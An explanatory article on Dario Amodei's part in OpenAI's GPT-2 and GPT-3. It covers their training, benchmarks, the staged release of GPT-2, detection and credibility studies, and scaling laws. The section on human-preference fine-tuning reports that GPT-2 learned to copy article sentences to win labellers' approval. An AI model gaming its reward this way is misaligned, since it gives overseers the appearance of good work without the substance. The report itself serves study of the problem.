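# Dario Amodei, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the debate over staged release

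## What was GPT-2, and what did Amodei contribute to it?

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. From 2016 to the end of 2020 he worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT, and co-wrote the papers on two of its early language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and can therefore write text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. People still argue over that decision, and often credit or blame Amodei personally.

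Amodei came to OpenAI from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. When OpenAI announced his hiring, it mentioned his work on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems. He led a safety team from 2016 to 2018, then became research director and held that post when GPT-2 came out. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of the company, *Empire of AI* (2025), he later became vice president of research, after planning for GPT-3 had begun. He still had that title when OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that he was leaving.

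### How the model works

GPT-2 has a single training objective. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257.) The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

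P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

To write, the program draws one token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text and starts again.

GPT-2's design included little that was new. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced the model, describes it as a direct scale-up of GPT, its 2018 predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Both are Transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and can take in 1,024 tokens of preceding text, twice as many as GPT.

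For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted training text from as many subjects and settings as possible. Common Crawl, a bulk archive of the web and the obvious source, contained a lot of gibberish, and filtering it by hand would have cost too much. They relied instead on the judgment of Reddit's users, collecting only pages linked from posts with at least three "karma", roughly the site's count of upvotes. This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest, they had about 8 million documents, or 40GB of text. They also excluded Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it, and the overlap could have made the results harder to interpret.

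Variety mattered because varied text might teach a model many tasks at once. In 2019, researchers usually built a language system by collecting thousands of labelled examples of one task, such as translation, and training on those. Such a system estimates P(output | input), while a general system would have to estimate P(output | input, task). Radford and his co-authors speculated that ordinary language could carry the information about the task. Text on the web contains many incidental examples of people performing tasks. In one passage from the training data, a man named Burr complains about the word "perfume" and says it sounds better in French, "parfum". A model that gets good at predicting sentences like that one also learns a little translation.

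### What it could do, and how well

The researchers therefore tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. To test summarisation, for example, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article. In web text, a summary tends to follow those characters, so the model was likely to continue with one. It generated 100 tokens, choosing each from the two most likely, and the researchers kept the first three sentences.

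GPT-2's summaries averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a summary that a person wrote. Without the "TL;DR:" they averaged 15.0, so a few characters of plain text were enough to prompt GPT-2 to summarize. But the summaries were poor. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the first three scored 31.6. GPT-2 also confused details, such as how many cars were involved in a crash.

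The scores that OpenAI advertised came from other tests, such as LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing. A person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess the word, and people score above 95%. GPT-2 got 63.24% right against a previous record of 59.23%, but its initial score was only 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of the errors were sensible continuations that did not finish the sentence, so they added a filter against stop words (very common words such as "the"), which raised the score to 63.24%. The earlier record is also not quite comparable, because that system chose only among words already in the passage, which puts 19% of the answers out of reach.

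Perplexity leaves less room for doubt. It is, roughly, the number of equally likely words that a model's prediction leaves open, and on LAMBADA it fell from 99.8 to 8.6. The comparison between GPT-2's own sizes is also informative, since the team tested all four in the same way:

| Parameters | Name in OpenAI's early posts | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117M | 12 | 45.99% |
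| 355 million | 345M | 24 | 55.48% |
| 774 million | 762M | 36 | 60.12% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5B | 48 | 63.24% |

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. In the standard example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. The researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the version to which the model assigned the higher probability. GPT-2 scored 70.70%, up from 63.7%, while people score more than 92%. The test has only 273 questions, so the improvement is about 19 questions. Memorisation does not explain it, because the team searched the training data and found only one question in a context that gave away the answer.

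GPT-2 did badly on factual questions, answering 4.1% correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30 to 50% correctly. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, tried a sample of 100 of the same questions and got 14 right. According to the paper, GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

The model was more impressive at generating free text, and OpenAI was fairly frank about its limits. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on topics that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do much worse on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. The team admitted in a footnote that it had picked the published samples by hand.

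### Why a safety researcher wanted a stronger language model

Amodei worked on AI safety, and his involvement in GPT-2 goes back to 2017, when he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training programs on human preferences. Reinforcement learning improves a program by rewarding it for good results, which works only if somebody can define "good" precisely enough to compute it. The 2017 method avoided the need for such a definition by having people compare short clips of a program's behaviour. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Researchers now call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a prominent early demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip.

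A backflip reveals little about human values. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to take the method beyond toy environments, and that the first GPT was too limited for this. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough for a real conversation about values and preferences.

Amodei has since put it more strongly. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the company's co-founders that Anthropic published, he calls human feedback "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models "weren't smart enough" for it. Another co-founder adds, and Amodei agrees, that the scaling work began inside Amodei's safety team partly as forecasting, because people might take safety seriously if the team could show where AI was heading.

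"The whole reason" is too strong for GPT-2. The paper's stated motive is to build a general system that needs no hand-labelled data for each new task, and it never presents the model as a step towards human feedback. Amodei himself gave Fortune a broader account in 2023, saying his group at OpenAI believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, but that scaling alone would not be enough. Still, he did not invent the safety motive afterwards. Hao's interview dates from 2019, and in September of that year OpenAI published the experiment he had described.

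### Teaching GPT-2 from human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Amodei was one of eight authors. GPT-2 produced four continuations of the same text, and a paid labeller picked the best. A reward model then learned to give each continuation a score r, so that the chance of a person picking the first of the four came out as

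exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

Reinforcement learning then altered GPT-2 to produce text with higher scores. Left at that, the model drifts into strings that score well and mean nothing; a run without safeguards produced phrases like "easily easily easily!". The authors therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

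Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, ρ is the original GPT-2, π is the version in training, and β sets the size of the penalty when π diverges from ρ.

Changing the model's style took surprisingly little data. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and went less well, even though labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

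The team acknowledged that this result was too good to be true, because the model had learned to copy. Its news summaries copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and labellers liked the article's first three sentences even better than the model's summaries. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the team checked 30 news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. But *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, concedes that the team itself preferred the human summaries. The team's explanation is that labellers wanted to work fast, and checking whether a summary copies is much quicker than checking whether it is good.

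One accident from the project shows how literally such a system optimizes its reward. A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but learned to produce the text labellers liked least. The researchers had told labellers to mark down sexually explicit text. By the time the researchers woke up, the run had finished and the model wrote only sexually explicit text.

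GPT-2 was thus just good enough for the kind of experiment Amodei had wanted. Ziegler and colleagues blamed their mixed results mainly on the quality of the human judgments, not on the size of the model. Two authors rating the same four options chose the same one only about 60% of the time, and an author and a labeller agreed about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### How much of GPT-2 was Amodei's?

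According to the biography on his website, Amodei "led the development" of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and is "the co-inventor" of RLHF. The RLHF claim has decent support, since he is the last author listed on the 2017 paper, though researchers had trained programs on human judgments in simpler ways for years before that.

Credit for GPT-2 is harder to divide, because the paper does not list individual contributions. It has six authors, in this order: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. Radford and Wu are marked as equal contributors, and a separate mark pairs Amodei with Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In this field, the first authors usually did most of the hands-on work and the last ones usually supervised it. Radford is also the contact for correspondence. The announcement omits Child and Luan from its author list, though it thanks them for their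 work on the model, and adds Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy, and Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hao's account fits the order of names reasonably well. She writes that Radford proved the idea with the first GPT, in a 2018 paper that Amodei did not co-write, and then began working with Amodei. In her account, Radford gathered the larger dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained bigger and bigger models. She credits Sutskever with the hypothesis that Transformers would benefit from this increase in data and size.

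When Amodei left, OpenAI used milder words than "led" in its farewell notice, crediting him with "collaborating with the team to build" both models and with setting the direction of research jointly with Sutskever. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to share the credit, since it was losing a senior researcher to a new venture. But Amodei has shared it too. When Fortune's interviewer said that he had "famously helped create GPT-2", he answered by talking about "a group of us".

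"Led" fairly describes Amodei's rank, and probably his part in training the larger models. It would be misleading if taken to mean that GPT-2 was his idea, because Radford started the line of models and Sutskever was Amodei's equal at the top of the research programme. Amodei has a much stronger claim to GPT-3, whose enormous size he personally pushed for.

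## How was GPT-2 released in stages, and what did the delay show?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no public plan to release the model in stages. It published the smallest of the four versions, with 124 million parameters, along with the paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code, and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

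### The reasons OpenAI gave in February

OpenAI listed four things that people might do with such a model: write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program might let them do it far more cheaply and on a far larger scale.

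OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and it thought GPT-2 might be an early case. It called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". But it argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, which people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had debated for years.

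OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

CNN put the matter more bluntly in a headline about an AI that wrote too well for its makers to release it to the public. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, spoke for the company in the article.

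### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May 2019, in an update to its February post. It meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. When OpenAI published the last model in November, it called this "our original staged release plan", although the plan dated from May rather than February.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the process, give a timeline that comes to this:

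| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it | Models still held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector | 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a model legal agreement for sharing | 1.5 billion |
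| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a better detector | None |

For the May release, OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest. It also thought that many groups could already train something comparable. It considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, what uses had appeared so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor, so outsiders could not check how it reached its decision.

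The August release is harder to reconcile with the evidence published with it. OpenAI reported that readers found GPT-2's news articles almost as convincing as real ones and that no detector was good enough. It said the research on readers had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", yet in the same post it released the 774-million-parameter model, twice the size of the previous one. It did so partly because the technology was spreading anyway. OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a copy of the full-size model. OpenAI planned to release its own within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model gave it reason not to.

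By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give the field a full test case. It had also seen people put the smaller versions to good use. Programmers had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, Grammarly had published research on using it to correct grammar, and others had used it to make chatbots, poetry and games.

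### What partners had to agree to

OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting GPT-2's output after fine-tuning. Some partners received the model itself under a non-commercial legal agreement, some used it through a secure interface, and some did both.

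Under the agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it to anyone else, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

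OpenAI held a partial veto over outside research on its own model, and nine of the fifteen people who signed the final report worked there, which affects how far the results can be trusted. They did publish findings that were awkward for a company about to release the model, so there is no particular reason to suspect suppression. But only two of the four partners, Cornell and Middlebury, had results in the final report, so there is less outside evidence than the list of partners suggests.

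### Could readers tell?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the surveys of readers. They first had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs. Each of the three larger models generated 20 versions, and the researchers picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for the real article. The results varied somewhat between groups of readers. In the group that OpenAI cited in August, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible and 83% judged the real ones credible.

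A small propaganda operation could realistically have human editors pick the best samples, but testing only those samples reveals little about automated spam. Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a simple program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a 1–10 scale.

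| Model | Mean credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The smallest of the three did significantly worse than the other two. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, which OpenAI cited as one reason it felt more comfortable releasing the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

That reading of the averages is fair but somewhat generous. With 200 readers per model, the survey could easily miss a small difference, and Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more people. The largest model also did better at the top of the scale, with 19 perfect scores against 14 for the next size down. Someone who generates many articles and uses only the best would benefit from that. The comparison also doesn't measure the risk of the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had already released.

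The readers' comments are in some ways more worrying than the scores. Many people noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. One reader did object that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written it.

### Could software tell?

OpenAI's researchers tried to build software that recognises GPT-2's writing. Their first detector, from May, compared how often single words and pairs of words occur in human and machine text. On an even mix of the two, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88% of the time for text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for text from the largest. The detector they released in November used RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it, and was about 95% accurate on text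 from the largest GPT-2.

That figure is lower for short texts. Accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Accuracy also depends on how the user draws words from the model's predictions. "Top-k" sampling chooses from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as 40. "Nucleus" sampling chooses from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%, so the size of the group changes from word to word. Nucleus samples were the hardest for the detector to classify. In the worst cases, when the researchers trained a detector on one kind of output and tested it on another, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

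Fine-tuning also makes GPT-2's output harder to detect. A simple method that used GPT-2's own probabilities to spot its output was right 83% to 85% of the time on text generated with top-k sampling. Accuracy dropped to 76% after the team fine-tuned the model generating the text on Amazon reviews.

Even 95% accuracy is not enough for most practical purposes, because most text online comes from people. Suppose a website has a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags were written by people. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and other signals, such as how fast an account posts or how many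 accounts share an internet address.

People do not reliably catch the machine text that detection software misses. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Daphne Ippolito and others in which paid online workers did about as well as chance at spotting machine text. University students who had first gone through some examples did much better. People also found top-k text harder to spot than nucleus text, the reverse of the pattern for software.

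### Extremist text

The Middlebury team asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to its cause. They fine-tuned a separate version on each of four collections of writing and speeches: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They then generated about 50 texts with each version and checked whether the vocabulary and topics matched the source material. They mostly did, and the four sets of output separated fairly cleanly by ideology. The models made some odd mistakes. For instance, the white supremacist version produced several lines arguing against Christianity before returning to its usual themes, possibly because one of its sources included opponents' arguments to rebut them.

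Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. The team tried GROVER, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes and detects fake news, and it missed most of the fine-tuned output. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few positive results are useful. If GROVER flags one or two percent of a network's posts, investigators have good reason to suspect that the network uses a language model.

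The researchers showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing. They did not test whether the imitations would persuade anyone, and a planned survey of expert and ordinary readers had not yet taken place.

### Watching for misuse

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed much of their interest to the press coverage in February. It found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no sharing of clearly malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Before the final release it saw some discussion of spam and phishing, but again no sign that anyone was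 building anything.

The monitoring produced decent evidence about amateurs, who are the least able to do serious harm, but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who have more money and skill and do not plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought such groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and acknowledged that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them. They knew several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2, but did not say what for.

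If readers and software often cannot recognise GPT-2's writing, successful misuse may also go unnoticed because it looks like ordinary spam or propaganda. OpenAI kept its largest model from the public until November, so nine months with little sign of misuse are weak evidence of what people would do with that model.

Clark, who had signed the February post, revisited the decision in 2024. He compared such forecasts to bets on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

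### The people who built their own

Such a delay works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and wrote in June 2019 that he intended to publish his version. He changed his mind after discussions with other researchers and titled his follow-up post "The hacker learns to trust".

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University made the opposite choice and published a similar model, OpenGPT-2, in August, partly to show that it could be done. Their title was "We replicated GPT-2 because you can too". From then until November, OpenAI was withholding a model that had a fairly close public substitute. All three students gave OpenAI comments on its final report, so the disagreement seems to have been friendly.

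These cases show how much the delay depended on persuading other developers to hold back, since OpenAI could not stop anyone from training a copy. Solaiman and colleagues admit they were largely unable to find out how far other groups had got. Some developers cooperated. GROVER's makers held back their larger versions at first, Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and AI21 Labs released a text generator only at a size that was already public. That restraint could last only as long as training a model took an unusual amount of money or skill. By 2024, according to Willison, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

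### Amodei's part in the decision

Amodei signed the February post, third of seven names. He did not sign the May update, which has eight names, or the final report. He therefore shares responsibility for the original decision to withhold GPT-2, while others, including Miles Brundage, Clark and Irene Solaiman, worked out and documented the staged release that followed. As research director, he may well have had a say in the later steps, but the bylines do not show it. The February post also does not show who first suggested withholding the model.

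Amodei publicly defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model in *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), an October New Yorker article about what predictive text might do to writing. He told Seabrook that a piece of writing had until then been "like a certificate that a human was involved in it", and now it no longer was.

Amodei showed Seabrook a version of the full GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the magazine's archive for the article. Given the opening of a 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway, the model continued it in a convincing New Yorker style, with details that included a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. Amodei also said that the model would take up conspiracy theories if prompted with them. Seabrook later added some of GPT-2's prose to a paragraph by the psychologist Steven Pinker and asked people to identify where the model's text began. Almost everyone,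 including Amodei, got it wrong.

Amodei did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in the February post or in his quoted remarks to Seabrook, though in 2026 people often repeat that he did. The word "dangerous" does not appear in the post, and Seabrook applies it to the full model in his own words, in a passage about using fine-tuning to fake reviews and propaganda. The phrase is understandable as shorthand for OpenAI's decision, since the company did withhold the model for fear of misuse and Amodei put his name to that. But it leaves out that he and his six co-signatories called the decision an experiment and were not sure it was right.

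## Why did Amodei push for GPT-3, and how was it released?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, about six months after it published the last of the GPT-2 models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the full GPT-2. Amodei pushed for a model that large partly because people on his team had found formulas that predicted how much better a larger model would perform.

### The scaling laws

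In 2014, Amodei began working on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company. His team's systems got steadily better with more data, computing power and parameters. He told the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) that these "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the same effect in language models. Amodei is the last of the ten authors, and the paper credits him with "guidance throughout the project", while Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led it. The team trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, which is its average prediction error on text it has not seen. (For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.) When data and training time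 were not the limit, the loss followed a simple curve:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Nc is a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of the error. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes nearly seven doublings:

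L(1.5 billion) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

L(175 billion) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 ≈ 1.60

The predicted loss falls by about 30%, which cuts perplexity from about ten equally likely next tokens to about five.

This was a bold extrapolation, because the largest model that Kaplan and his co-authors had tested was more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, and they had no theory to explain why the curve held. They also calculated that their formulas would eventually contradict each other, at roughly a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second.) They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI was building fairly close to the point where the formulas had to fail. The formulas also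 didn't predict which tasks a model with a lower loss could do.

The paper's advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data has held up worse than the rest of it. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times larger but only about twice as much training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. The team's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. The usual rule of thumb drawn from that work is about 20 tokens per parameter.

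*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to two choices in the earlier study, which left out the embeddings and used small models, where embeddings make up a large share of the parameters. Applying both choices to the Chinchilla formula gives almost exactly the earlier study's advice. Under the Chinchilla rule, OpenAI could have got better results from the same computing power by training a smaller model on more text. But the correction doesn't change the idea that mattered most to Amodei, that more computing power brings predictable gains.

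### The case for scaling first

Hao gives the fullest account of how Amodei argued for GPT-3 inside OpenAI. After GPT-2, she writes, he came to think that larger language models might be the fastest path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of intellectual work. He thought they probably wouldn't be enough on their own. But OpenAI had just warned the world about the dangers of GPT-2, and a much stronger model could make them worse. Amodei argued that OpenAI should still scale up as fast as possible, but not release the result immediately. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed.

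The argument is that if somebody is going to build such models anyway, a careful laboratory that builds them first has time to study the risks and find ways to reduce them before others have them. The larger its lead, the more time it has, so a modest step would have defeated the purpose. By April 2019 OpenAI had a somewhat larger GPT-2, which it demonstrated to Bill Gates while Microsoft was considering an investment, but Hao reports that Amodei was not interested in a modest expansion.

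Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training such models, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. At the time, researchers considered a model large if training it took a few dozen chips. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work. Others thought smaller steps would be more measured, scientific and predictable.

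The case for smaller steps was good, and close to the reasoning behind OpenAI's own staged release. Smaller steps would also have tested the scaling curve before the company committed so much to it. But OpenAI would have given up its lead. Amodei argued for GPT-3 on safety grounds, and he had powerful allies with other reasons to build it. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling Transformers, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

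It is unclear whether he got all 10,000 chips. The GPT-3 paper says only that the model was trained on V100s on "part of" a Microsoft cluster. Big Technology reports that the project got 50–60% of OpenAI's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars. An estimate in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* put the cost of training alone at more than $12 million.

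### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but is ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. It has 96 layers and can take in 2,048 tokens. The team also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to see how performance changed with size.

They needed far more text, so they went back to Common Crawl, the web archive that the GPT-2 team had rejected as too full of gibberish. This time they trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled better sources, such as the Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-2. The filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. They sampled the better sources more heavily, so the model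 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the Common Crawl text.

The paper's main subject is few-shot learning. The user gives the model a prompt containing examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. On LAMBADA, the missing-word test on which GPT-2 needed a special filter to reach 63%, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several. The examples served the same purpose as the filter by showing that the answer had to be a single word. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percentage points, so a model had to be large to benefit.

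The effect of size is even clearer in arithmetic. Given examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones and only about 10% of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit additions right only about half the time. The researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17 of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one.

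GPT-3 still had odd weaknesses. It did no better than chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese would melt in the fridge. A bug had left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored GPT-3 on the questions that did not overlap with its training data. Most results barely changed. They could not tell whether the model really learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training.

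Participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came just from a bigger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The GPT-3 team, however, expected pure text prediction to hit limits. They suggested learning goals from people as one way forward, citing a paper Amodei had co-written on training GPT-2 with human preferences.

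The paper has 31 authors and, unlike the GPT-2 paper, lists what each of them did. According to the last entry, Amodei "designed and led the research", which directly supports his claim to have led GPT-3. He also helped to build the models and training systems, run the training experiments, set up the tests and write the paper. The list credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, Alec Radford with first showing few-shot learning in language models, and Sutskever with advocating scale early.

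### The news-article test

The surveys of GPT-2's readers had measured how credible they found its stories. For GPT-3, OpenAI asked people whether a person or a machine had written an article. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had each model write an article of about 200 words for each one, without picking out the best results by hand. They gave every model three earlier news articles as examples, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat a headline as a tweet and reply to it.

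About 80 people in the United States judged each model. Under each headline, they read either the real article or the model's version, then chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Another group read articles from a deliberately bad model, to check that people were paying attention.

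| Model that wrote the machine articles | Average accuracy of readers |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 1.3 billion (close to the full GPT-2 in size) | 62% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

These figures leave out the "I don't know" answers, which made up 7.8% of responses for GPT-3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3 runs from 49% to 54%, so there was no clear sign that readers could do better than guessing. Longer articles did not help them. Another group of about 80 people also averaged 52% on GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, based on 12 Reuters stories, against 88% for the control.

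Results varied a lot between articles. Only 12% of readers correctly identified GPT-3's story about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written, while 61% identified a rambling one about Joaquin Phoenix and his tuxedo. The test measured only whether the writing looked human. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and made up the details, so a reader who checked the facts would have had a much better chance of spotting its articles.

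GPT-3 was more worrying than GPT-2 by the standard OpenAI had used for the earlier model. Brown and colleagues called the result "a concerning milestone". But they had found no successful misuse of language models since GPT-2 came out, and the threat analysts they consulted saw no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They expected criminals to take more interest once models became reliable enough to run without a person checking the output.

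### Selling access instead of publishing the model

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI said it had to reconsider how to release its models because GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model. It chose an API, which lets customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's continuation back.

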